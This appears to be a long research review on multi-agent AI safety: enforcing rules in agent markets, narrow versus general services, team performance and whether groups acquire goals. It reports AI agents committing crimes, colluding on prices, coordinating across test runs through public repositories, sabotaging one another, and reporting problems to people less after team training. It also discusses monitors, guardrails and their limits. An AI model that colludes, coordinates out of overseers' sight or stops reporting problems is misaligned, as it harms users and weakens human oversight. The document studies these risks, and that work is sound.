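In one study with five runs per condition, agents committed 191 crimes when nobody enforced the rules and 267 when witnesses could report crimes for punishment. A tamper-proof record of every action made little difference, with 260 crimes. There were no crimes when the system blocked criminal actions before they took effect. In a follow-up that made reporting easier, the typical punished agent committed another crime within one hour of game time.

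One agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, committed most of the crimes, and the paper concludes that punishment has little effect on an agent whose instructions stay the same. The paper's figures suggest that the penalty was also too small. A threat or a punch gained the offender 80 points, and a proven report took away 210. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so even if every report were proven, the expected penalty was only about 69 points, less than the gain. The penalty therefore did not meet the condition pS ≥ Δπ, and the study does not show that a larger one would have failed.

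Fines could influence behavior more easily in the two-firm market, because the firms wanted profit and the fines took it away. A narrow service may not respond to a fine at all. Fining the firm behind the city's battery service would change the service's behavior only if its developers subtracted the fine from its score in training. Blocking an action doesn't depend on training, and it should work especially well on narrow services because their few actions are easy to list.

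Blocking forbidden actions also has a limit, since a service can do harm using only permitted ones. The battery service that held back power on hot evenings did so by not discharging, which it was allowed to do. Collusion usually consists of permitted actions too. So besides blocking forbidden actions in advance, people need monitors and penalties for harmful patterns of permitted ones.

### Leaks, evasion and a referee who cheats

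A market would be safe if it were perfectly insulated, but Tomašev and colleagues accept in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a sandbox must affect the outside world to have any value. They call this tension the "leakage problem". The city wants its bidding service to buy real power, for example, and every purchase affects the world outside the sandbox. People could approve each consequential action, but agents might make more decisions than anyone could review, or learn to manipulate the reviewers.

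Agents may also find ways to coordinate that nobody listed. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes copies of the model Mythos 5 that used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. A battery controller that can send only numbers has far fewer ways to coordinate, though it could still signal to a competitor through its prices.

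Firms might avoid the supervised market, because safety checks take time and money and a careful agent may lose customers to a careless one. Tomašev and colleagues hope that buyers will pay extra for certified agents, but admit that the risks are hard to estimate in advance. Their idea is most plausible when the buyer would suffer the harm. The city has good reason to pay for a reliable battery service, because its own lights would go out. A company buying an agent that floods other people's databases with junk has no such reason, and would need a tax or a law to give it one. Electricity is also unusually easy to police, because every supplier needs the same wires and the grid operator can refuse to connect one, whereas two software firms can link their agents without anyone's permission.

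Four layers help much less if they fail together. If each layer independently missed one dangerous event in ten, all four would miss only one in 10,000. If the same flaw defeated every layer, they would still miss one in ten. This could happen, for example, if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges that settle disputes all ran on the same model. Tomašev and colleagues say their case depends on the failures being largely uncorrelated, but they do not show that the failures would be.

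Whoever enforces the rules is another common point of failure. The authors warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could capture the system and turn it against others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested this by dividing their ten agents among three organisations and letting one run the platform. When that organisation was honest, no agent committed a crime. When it cheated, its agents committed 71 crimes, it upheld none of 42 complaints, and it punished innocent agents on all 55 of its false reports. When each organisation instead checked every action itself, the same tricks led to no crimes or false punishments.

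These outcomes followed almost entirely from the design, since the researchers had scripted the cheating and the agents had no way to attack the checks. The agents' response was less predictable. Those in the honest organisations filed more complaints as the cheating went on, from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, but none succeeded. They didn't try to retaliate more than before, and no agent proposed expelling a member of the cheating organisation. At least in this experiment, the agents did not repair a corrupt institution by themselves.

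Perhaps the most basic objection is that markets produce some of the harm this approach relies on them to prevent. In a pilot described in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), two firms run by the model GPT-6-Luna set prices in five simulated markets. The competitive price was $1.47, and the monopoly price was $1.93. Collusion formed in three markets, and in the other two the price stayed above the monopoly price. Expelling an offender did not help, because the new firms also opened above the monopoly price. The setup may partly explain these results, since it showed the firms a price ceiling and they started near it. But the results are a warning for any scheme that relies on suspending bad agents and on competition to prevent further harm.

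A market can also treat people unequally when no agent breaks a rule. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents bought and sold employees' real belongings, and nobody approved the individual deals. According to Hyland-Wood and colleagues, the agents closed 186 deals for 69 people in a week. People with stronger models got better results and those with weaker ones did not notice, yet no agent had done anything that a reputation system would punish.

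Tomašev and colleagues anticipate much of this. They propose taxes on harmful side effects, checks for price-fixing and limits on how much computing power one group may control. Each proposal requires someone to measure the harm first, which was the difficulty in Christiano's story of slow failure. Tomašev and colleagues also do not insist on markets for everything, since agents could instead cooperate deliberately in closely aligned groups. They leave open which arrangement suits which kind of work.

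## Will AI services stay narrow and separate?

Rules between AI systems matter most if there are many systems. Drexler expected many narrow ones, while his critics expected general systems to absorb them. His expectation of narrow systems has held up poorly since 2019, because by late 2026 the best-known AI agents run mostly on general models. But developers often divide a large task among several agents with limited roles, so his expectation of separate systems has held up better.

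### The record from 2019 to 2026

In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler explains how narrow services could cover every task. He pictures the tasks as a floor and each service as a tile on it. Software would place each request on the floor and find the nearest service, as an online shop finds products similar to one a customer has viewed. If no service covered that spot, the request would go to a service that builds new ones. If this matching worked well, no single model would need to handle a wide range of tasks.

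In a 2019 discussion of Drexler's report, Wei Dai doubted that AI services would stay narrow. A service that predicts how a new technology will disrupt society may need general reasoning, and a system with general reasoning could replace many of the narrow services. Dai thought that once such a system existed, the world would no longer fit Drexler's model.

Dai's expectation fits the products that followed. The AI Agent Index covers 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, including chat assistants, web browsers and tools for office work. Most of them relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, and only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own models. The index leaves out agents built for a single field, as well as the narrow programs that firms still use to forecast demand and control machinery, so it can't show how common narrow AI is overall.

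One of Drexler's own arguments helps explain why a few models came to serve so many products. A maker of self-driving cars pools the whole fleet's experience, trains one driving system and copies it to every car. With N cars, gathering a given amount of experience takes 1/N of the time it would take one car, and each car bears 1/N of the training cost. Drexler used this to criticise the picture of an AI that learns alone, as a person does, but the same arithmetic applies across jobs. A developer who can spread the cost of one training run over translation, coding and legal work has an advantage over rivals who train a separate model for each, as long as the general model does each job well enough.

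Gwern's prediction that tools would become agents has also held up well. The browser agents in the index carry out whole tasks with little chance for the user to step in, and some newer agents have no natural stopping point. *The Agent Board* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents that outlast a single conversation, cites OpenAI's "dots", always-on AI coworkers launched in September 2026. An always-on agent can do one bounded job after another, as an employee does, but it fits Drexler's definition of a service only if each job ends and the agent carries no goal over from it.

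Drexler was more accurate about how developers would organise the work. In 2019 he argued that they build capable systems by combining parts, and that it is misleading to imagine them dividing up an all-purpose mind. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, counts 584 works on how agents carry out such tasks, 338 of which concern coordination among several agents. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

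The members of these teams are usually general models in narrow roles. *MS-Eval* (2026), a test of how well agents delegate, describes a typical arrangement. A main agent splits the task and creates sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own instructions, sees only its own part of the work, can use only a short list of tools, and returns its result to the main agent. This is close to Drexler's open agency model, and the sub-agents meet most of his definition of a service, but only while the restrictions hold.

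The critics were therefore right about the models, since a single model now does many jobs that once needed separate programs. Drexler was right about much of the structure around them. Shah's refined prediction, that structured systems would remain in use longest for the hardest tasks, fits the evidence best. The 10,000-agent team, for example, worked on a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

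### When several agents beat one

Developers have less reason to keep agents separate if one agent can do the job as well. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers. In the other three, an orchestrator directed the agents, the agents debated as equals, or both. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, in 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget, so a team could not do better just by using more computing.

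| Task | Success of a single agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was almost zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because the work divides easily. A single agent had to search news and company filings one after the other, and often did not get far enough. An orchestrator could give the news to one agent, the filings to another and the company's operations to a third, and then combine their findings.

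In the video game Minecraft, each crafting step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked a stock of materials that everyone could already see, so only one agent did necessary work. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents usually stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time. Of their findings, this one held up best under stricter statistical checks. It suggests that better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, though people will then attempt harder ones. The models in the study date from 2025 and the largest teams had nine agents, so the threshold may differ for current models or much larger groups.

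Tran and Kiela (2026) give a theoretical reason why one agent should be hard to beat in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. Let C be everything a single agent has in front of it, M the messages that agents in a team pass on, and Y the correct answer. Since the agents write the messages from C, the messages cannot hold more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

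Here I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. An agent that makes perfect use of C will therefore do at least as well as one that works from another agent's summary of it. Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require linking several facts, using three families of models. When a single agent and a team had the same limit on total reasoning, the single agent matched or beat all five kinds of team tested, except at the smallest limit, where none of them could reason much. But real models lose track of details in long texts, so a team may do better when each member handles a shorter text.

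Whether a team helps also depends on where the task is divided. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw a task as a network of steps, with a link wherever a later step depends on an earlier one. A "bridge" is a link whose removal would cut the network in two. The city's transformer repair has a bridge between diagnosis and buying, because the buying service needs little more than the part number from the diagnosis. There is no bridge between buying power and scheduling the batteries for the same evening, because each decision affects the other hour by hour.

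Cutting a task at a bridge can save a lot of computing, because an agent normally rereads its history at every step. Suppose each step adds one unit to the history. A single agent taking 100 steps rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 units. Two agents taking 50 steps each reread 2 × 1,225 = 2,450 units, plus at most 50 for the one result that passes between them. The split cuts the rereading by about half, if the cut is in the right place and nobody has found a way to shorten the history.

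In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent solved 76.7 per cent of a set of command-line tasks, while three standard team methods solved between 67 and 72 per cent. On everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 53.6, and two of the three team methods scored higher, at 59.9 and 65.9. Yuan and colleagues' own method, which creates a new agent only where it predicts a bridge, scored 71.8 on the everyday tasks and nearly matched the single agent on the command-line tasks. Allowing more agents did not reliably improve results.

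None of the models in these studies had been specially trained to work in a team. Zarov and colleagues, at the company General Reasoning, trained a model to do so. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, which are copies of the same model with different job descriptions. They share a message board and files, work against a deadline, and receive one reward for the team's result. With eight specialists, the score on difficult mathematical proofs rose from 23.8 to 39.0 per cent. The team beat a single copy on 12 of 16 tests, but working as a team did not help with coding. Two other models did worse on 12 of the 16 tests when they used the same team set-up without this training.

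Most of the team's gain came from doing more work. A single agent allowed to write as much as the whole team achieved about four fifths of that gain. The team's clearer advantage was speed, since it reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time. Businesses care about speed, so they may keep using teams even where a single agent would do as well given more time.

The members of such a team are less separate than their roles suggest, because they share an underlying model and learned to pursue a shared reward. In safety tests, they almost always refused to take harmful actions, but training made them less likely to report problems to people in two of three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training never rewarded such reports, but they did not test that explanation.

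The "specialists" in these studies are general models that differ in their instructions, tools and information, so none of the studies compares narrow systems with a general one. The results provide good evidence about when to divide work, but little about whether a model that can only do finance would beat a general model in the same role.

### Agents that divide the work themselves

Anthropic tested larger groups of agents without assigning specialities. It gave 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own computer and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent made the final decision on each. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents independently, each searching an assigned part of the code.

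The coordinating agents, running Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), or about ten flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about three per million. But the independent agents had been told to search the core code, and roughly half of the flaws the coordinating agents found were outside it. Within the core code, the two groups found about the same number of flaws per token. Much of the coordinating agents' advantage may therefore have come from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find.

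The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a company would find more by using both. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects this specialisation to outperform uncoordinated search in future. The specialisation resembles Drexler's division of labour, except that each agent keeps all its other abilities.

Agents can find security flaws one at a time, but the parts of a large program have to work together. Anthropic also had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. It tried organizing them with simple instructions to form teams, with a list of roles, and with a hierarchy under one chief executive. The games were bad under all three arrangements. They ran too fast for people to follow, and their screens made little sense.

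The models differed in how they shared the work. Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files and abandoned changes that conflicted. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and completed most of their changes.

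In this case, developers kept the agents separate because they coordinated poorly. If later models resemble Sonnet 5, developers will have one less reason to do so. The agents' roles would then overlap more, and it would be harder to tell which agent was responsible for what.

### What it costs to use specialists

A team of agents is worthwhile only if its benefits outweigh the extra work of coordinating it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent finished a task in about 7 turns, while a team with an orchestrator took about 28. They estimate that doubling the size of a team roughly triples the number of turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) describes a similar limit in building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose after that, while total use kept growing. These limits depend on the task, and OpenAI's 10,000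 agents show that a much larger team can be worthwhile on a hard enough problem.

Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to survive because they are cheaper to run. A firm also has to pay for building and maintaining the specialist. Suppose a general model costs g per job, a specialist costs s per job, and the specialist's upkeep costs F a year. The specialist is cheaper for a firm with N jobs a year if

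N(g − s) > F

If g is 1 cent, s is 0.1 cents and F is $9,000, the firm needs more than a million jobs a year to justify the specialist. If both running costs fall to a tenth and F stays the same, the specialist is still ten times cheaper per job, but the firm needs more than ten million jobs a year. Falling prices can therefore help general models even when specialists get cheaper to run at the same rate.

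The upkeep could fall too. If AI services become good at building other services, as Drexler expects, F might shrink as fast as the running costs. Firms also use more AI as it gets cheaper, which raises N. Narrow systems have advantages besides price. A battery controller has to respond within a fraction of a second, and engineers can test a small program with two possible actions far more thoroughly than a large language model.

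Routing, in which software sends each job to the cheapest model that can do it, will probably keep many small models in use. But these models may not be narrow. A router could send jobs to large and small versions of the same general model, and the small version might still write software, give legal advice and plan a holiday.

The comparison with human specialists also has limits. A hospital employs both surgeons and accountants partly because each takes years to train. Anthropic points out that people can copy or repurpose an AI agent at will, and that explaining a job to another agent takes about as much work as doing it. Economic pressure alone will probably preserve narrow systems where the same job comes up very often, or where speed and testing matter most. It gives us much less reason to think that narrow systems will do most of the world's planning and office work.

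### Keeping AI narrow by choice or by law

People could still decide to keep AI narrow even if the market would not. In the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI is most dangerous when one system combines high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better at it than any scientist, but it does one job and takes no action. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on the road. Aguirre would let developers build systems with high levels of one or two of these properties, but not all three. The measures he proposes include limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and much stricter legal liability for developers whose systems come close to combining all three.

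In the city, this would permit all five electricity services and rule out a general AI manager with a standing order to keep power cheap. It also gives people much of what they want from AI, including new medicines and better forecasts.

Such a rule is hardest to apply to a collection of systems. A forecaster, a planner and a program that carries out plans might each pass the test but together have all three properties. A regulator would have to assess the whole collection and reassess it whenever someone added a part. A strict rule would also take away products that customers already use, because by late 2026 many companies sell general models that act with little supervision.

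Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would keep AI's broad knowledge but remove its agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and several colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One develops theories to explain what people have observed, and the other uses those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that show its uncertainty. Unlike Drexler's bounded agents, the system would have no goals in the world and would take no actions.

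The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acted, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a simple program would block the action if that probability were too high. Suppose the city set the limit at one in 10,000. If the battery service planned to hold back power on a hot evening and the Scientist AI estimated a one in 500 chance of a dangerous blackout, the program would block the plan.

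Competition is the main objection to both proposals. A user could turn a question-answering system into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and having another program carry out the answer. Some users would have strong reasons to do so. Drexler's claim that general agents offer no compelling value is about what an economy needs to produce, but a person who wants more money may prefer an agent that earns it without supervision, even if the economy as a whole gains nothing from it.

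A guardrail lets firms keep their agents, which makes it easier to accept than a ban. But it still takes time and sometimes blocks a profitable action, so each firm is tempted to drop it, just like the ten firms that could gain by removing a human check. Voluntary restraint is therefore unlikely to last in a competitive market. A law that applied to every firm would remove most of the advantage of cheating.

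Such a law might be easier to enforce because most of the agents in the AI Agent Index depend on three families of models, so rules for a handful of developers would reach a large share of the products. Although this concentration is evidence against Drexler's description of the future, it would help put his recommendation into practice. But the United States and China would probably both have to take part, and models that anyone can download would remain difficult to control.

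### What would settle the question

The most useful missing experiment would compare narrow specialists directly with general models. Researchers would train separate models for finance, law and repair work, put them in a team, and compare them with copies of one general model in the same roles at the same total cost. Kim and colleagues made a small start by mixing different models in teams for web research. Under an orchestrator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model. But all the models were general ones, so the result doesn't show what real specialists could do. If specialists did better across many fields, and continued to do better after each new general model appeared, the evidence for Drexler's original description would be much stronger.

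Researchers could test whether separation is temporary by repeating the comparisons between one agent and several on the hardest current tasks. If Shah is right, teams will keep an advantage on the hardest tasks and lose it on older ones. If a single agent began to win even on the hardest tasks, with the same amount of computing as a team and no more time, developers would have little reason other than safety to divide the work.

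Researchers could also follow the same products for several years and record which tools each agent may use, how long it runs without a person's approval, and whether its instructions have an end date. They would need to include the single-field agents that the AI Agent Index leaves out. If companies loosen these limits every year to make their products more useful, the services will become general agents, even if companies still describe each one as narrow.

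## Can a group pursue a goal that no member has?

Even if AI services stay separate, a group of them might act like a single agent with a goal that nobody gave it. Drexler argued that a system of rational parts need not be a rational agent, but some such systems are. Identifying them requires a clear idea of what it means to have a goal, and the best-known mathematical definition is too loose to help.

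### Why consistent choices do not imply a goal

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem sets four conditions on an agent's choices:

- The agent can compare any two options, and either prefers one or is indifferent.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C.
- If it ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.

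An agent that meets all four acts as if it were maximising its expected utility.

An agent that violates the conditions can end up worse off by its own standards. Some writers on AI risk therefore expected a very capable system to meet the conditions, since it could notice and fix any inconsistency that left it worse off. Many of them also pictured such a system pursuing some outcome in the world, along with instrumental subgoals that would help achieve it.

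That further step does not follow, according to Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, because any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened to a system so far, and a an action it could take next. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a faulty controller charges and discharges a battery in a senseless fixed pattern, with one action an hour. A utility function that awards one point for each action matching the pattern would give it 24 points over a day, more than any other behaviour would score. The controller therefore maximises this utility function, but it would do nothing to stop an engineer from unplugging it.

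Shah objected only to the inference from intelligence to goals, and left open whether people would build goal-directed systems for other reasons. One obvious reason is that they want results. Training that rewards results will tend to remove behaviour that keeps returning to where it started. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that the consistency arguments do give some reason to expect goals. *There are no coherence theorems* argues against them, disputing that a system must either act like a utility maximiser or waste resources.

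A useful definition of a goal has to exclude the faulty controller. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent if assuming it has beliefs and goals makes its behaviour "usefully and voluminously predictable". Shah's utility function fails this test because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the system will do. Assuming that a system wants to win at chess passes the test, because we can then predict that it will make good moves in positions nobody has seen.

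### Consistent members and an inconsistent group

Suppose the city has a million dollars for equipment and lets three of its electricity services vote on how to spend it. The forecasting service ranks sensors first because they improve its forecasts, and batteries second because they compensate for its errors. The battery service ranks batteries first, then a spare transformer that would let it deliver more power. The repair service ranks the transformer first, then sensors that detect faults, and puts batteries last because they would need maintenance.

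| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Sensors | Batteries | Transformer |
| Battery | Batteries | Transformer | Sensors |
| Repair | Transformer | Sensors | Batteries |

Each service has a consistent ranking, but the group does not. Sensors beat batteries, batteries beat the transformer, and the transformer beats sensors, each by two votes to one.

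This could cost the city money. If it has ordered batteries and each change to the order costs $1,000, the services will vote to switch to sensors, then to the transformer, then back to batteries. After three votes, the city has its original order and $3,000 less, though no single service would have made all three changes.

A rule that a defeated option cannot return would stop the cycle, but the outcome would then depend on the order of the votes. If the services vote first on sensors against batteries, sensors win and then lose to the transformer. If they start with batteries against the transformer, batteries win and then lose to sensors. The option that enters last always wins, so an orchestrator with no vote could choose the outcome by setting the order.

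The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and the economist Kenneth Arrow later proved that no method of combining rankings that meets a few modest conditions can avoid every problem of this kind. This is partly reassuring for AI safety, because a group that keeps reversing its decisions will struggle to carry out a long plan. But there is a simple remedy for the cycles, and it can give the group a direction that most members would have voted against.

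### A conclusion that every member rejects

Groups can also reason from one judgement to another. Suppose the services agree that the city should switch off a transformer tonight if it is overheating and the grid can run without it, and only then. They vote as follows:

| Service | Is it overheating? | Can the grid run without it? | Switch it off tonight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
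| Forecasting | Yes | No | No |
| Battery | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every service has reasoned correctly, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the group votes on the conclusion, the transformer stays on. If it votes on the premises and works out the conclusion from them, it switches the transformer off against the judgement of two of its three members.

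Legal scholars noticed this pattern in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case, in which three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these premises, so a two-to-one majority accepts each premise. All three workers vote against the sacrifice, but the group will make it if it reasons from the premises that the majority accepts.

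List and Pettit proved that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. When questions are logically connected, no procedure can accept any combination of rational individual judgements, count every member equally, treat every question the same way and still always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements. A group must therefore sometimes contradict itself or overrule its members on a particular question.

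A group that overrules its members could acquire a goal in the same way. Suppose a program gives the services the standing goal of acquiring a power station whenever they vote that the city needs more reserve power, that owning a station would provide it, and that the budget allows the purchase. If their votes follow the pattern of the three workers', the group will adopt that goal even though every service would have advised against it.

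In this sense, a group really can pursue a goal that no member has. But a collection of services can do this only if something counts the votes, draws the conclusion, remembers it and assigns the work. If people write a program to do that, they can see what it does and could require it to refuse any conclusion that most members reject. The risk is greater if the agents develop the procedure themselves.

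### When a group is an agent

A group that reaches a conclusion may still do nothing about it. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) sets three conditions for an agent. It must have states that represent how things are, which serve as beliefs, states that represent how things should be, which serve as goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on both.

List argues that companies, courts and states can meet these conditions, because social scientists cannot explain their behaviour well without treating them as agents. Workers do not form an agent just by striking together, since each worker's own aims explain the strike. Members of a group agent can still disagree sharply about what it should do.

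By this standard, the city's five services are not a group agent. They all rely on one demand forecast, which is something like a shared belief, but nothing represents a target for the group as a whole. The score each firm uses is enough to explain what its service does. The same reasoning applies to many cases of price-fixing by AI agents. Pierucci and colleagues note that such collusion can result from each agent successfully pursuing its assigned goal. The collusion does real harm, but each agent already had the goal of making a profit.

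AI systems could meet List's conditions in several ways. Shared memory can give a group common beliefs and hold it to its past decisions. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers cuts to other spending in September, it has to take both decisions into account or revise them. A file of past decisions could bind a group of AI agents in the same way, even after new agents had replaced all the agents that made those decisions.

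Agents that run on the same model have similar knowledge and habits, which makes it easier for them to predict one another, but the shared model does not give them a common goal. In Anthropic's server experiment, the three copies of the same model sabotaged one another because their tasks were incompatible.

Training with a common reward comes closer, because it favours whatever helps the team succeed. Zarov and colleagues trained their team of specialists this way. But the agents may learn habits that earned the reward without representing the reward as a goal, and those habits may not help the team in a new situation.

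An orchestrator can supply beliefs, a goal and the means to act. If it gives instructions to pursue its own goal, though, that goal belongs to a member. Such a system is more capable of planned harm than a loose collection, but investigators also know to examine the orchestrator.

### Measuring coordination in a group

Researchers can measure whether agents act as more than a collection of individuals. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of language models a guessing game in which their guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and did not know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

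Agents do badly in this game when they all react in the same way. Suppose ten agents each guess 50, for a total of 500, and the target is 430. After hearing "too high", they all lower their guesses by 10 and the total falls to 400. After hearing "too low", they all raise them by 10 and the total returns to 500. They could repeat this forever. To reach the target, some agents must change their guesses while others keep theirs.

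In the main experiment, Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a persona, with details such as age, occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl looked for "synergy", which is information that agents provide together but not separately. One of the measures was

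S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is again the amount of information one quantity provides about another. A positive S means that the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the agents' guesses do when the information from each guess is added up.

Tests pooled across groups found synergy under all three conditions. When the groups were tested individually, only about 3.5 per cent passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, which is no more than chance would produce. The measure is therefore not yet reliable enough to identify a coordinated group in practice.

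The conditions differed more clearly when Riedl measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing in the plain and persona conditions, but they were clearly predictive when agents had to think about one another. Those agents also settled into more distinct roles. Three agents' guesses predicted little more than those of the most informative pair among them, which suggests that each agent was adjusting to the group's overall result rather than taking part in a complicated three-way arrangement.

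The instruction did not significantly raise the overall success rate. Groups were more successful when they showed both synergy and redundancy (overlap in what the agents' behaviour revealed). Neither alone predicted success. Riedl interprets this to mean that groups need both a shared objective and complementary contributions, as human teams do. Coordination also became harder as groups grew, with each extra member cutting the odds of success by about 8 per cent in preliminary tests with 3 to 15 agents.

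The experiment shows that a few words in a prompt can change how a group coordinates, but it doesn't show a group acquiring a goal, because every agent had the same goal from the start. The result also depended on models that could reason about other agents. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to escape the back-and-forth pattern. Riedl's measures require only a record of numbers, so engineers could apply them to battery controllers as easily as to language models. Riedl notes that much simpler learning systems can also produce synergy, so synergy isn't evidence of sophisticated thought.

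### Finding out what a system is trying to do

Coordination and goals need different tests. Pierucci and colleagues review research on two ways to look for goals in single models. One is to ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and see whether a single utility function fits its answers. Larger models gave more consistent answers, and researchers could recover some of the fitted utility values from the models' internal activity. This is evidence that stated preferences become more coherent as models improve, but a model may not act on the preferences it states.

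The other way is to change the situation and see which result the system still pursues. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. The agents had learned to go right, which the researchers could not have discovered from the agents' success or reward during training.

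The CoinRun test would also work on a group. If engineers suspect that several services are working together to keep a power line switched off, they can block one service and watch the others. If the group has that goal, the others should find another way to keep the line off, which they would have no reason to do if the result had been an accident. The test is less informative when each member has its own reason to pursue the same result, as price-fixing firms do.

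### Do capable systems fail consistently?

A system that pursues the wrong goal should make the same kind of mistake again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail this way or more randomly. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

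For example, suppose a forecasting service makes repeated estimates from the same data. If every estimate is 30 megawatts too high, the average squared error is 900, all from bias. If half are 30 too high and half are 30 too low, the average squared error is still 900, but it all comes from variance. If half are 40 too high and half are exactly right, the average estimate is 20 too high. Bias and variance each contribute 400 to the average squared error, so error-incoherence is 50 per cent.

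Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent it was, meaning that more of its error came from variance across attempts. Question difficulty does not fully explain this result, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as accurate.

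Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

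Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a catastrophe caused by one agent pursuing such a goal is less likely, and harm without a planner is relatively more important.

The paper's results on groups are less comforting. Averaging the answers from several attempts by o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. In the forecasting example, averaging 16 independent estimates would cut the variance from 400 to 25 and leave the bias at 400, so error-incoherence would drop from 50 per cent to about 6 per cent. A group of copies that averages its answers can therefore be much more coherent than any one copy, including in its mistakes. The paper warns that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, because agents can't undo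 them and try again. But agents could still compare plans before acting.

Several replies limit what can be concluded from the study about dangerous goals. Consistent error does not require a goal. The error of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high has no variance, but the thermometer has no goal. Many narrow programs always give the same output for the same input, so by this measure all their errors are perfectly coherent.

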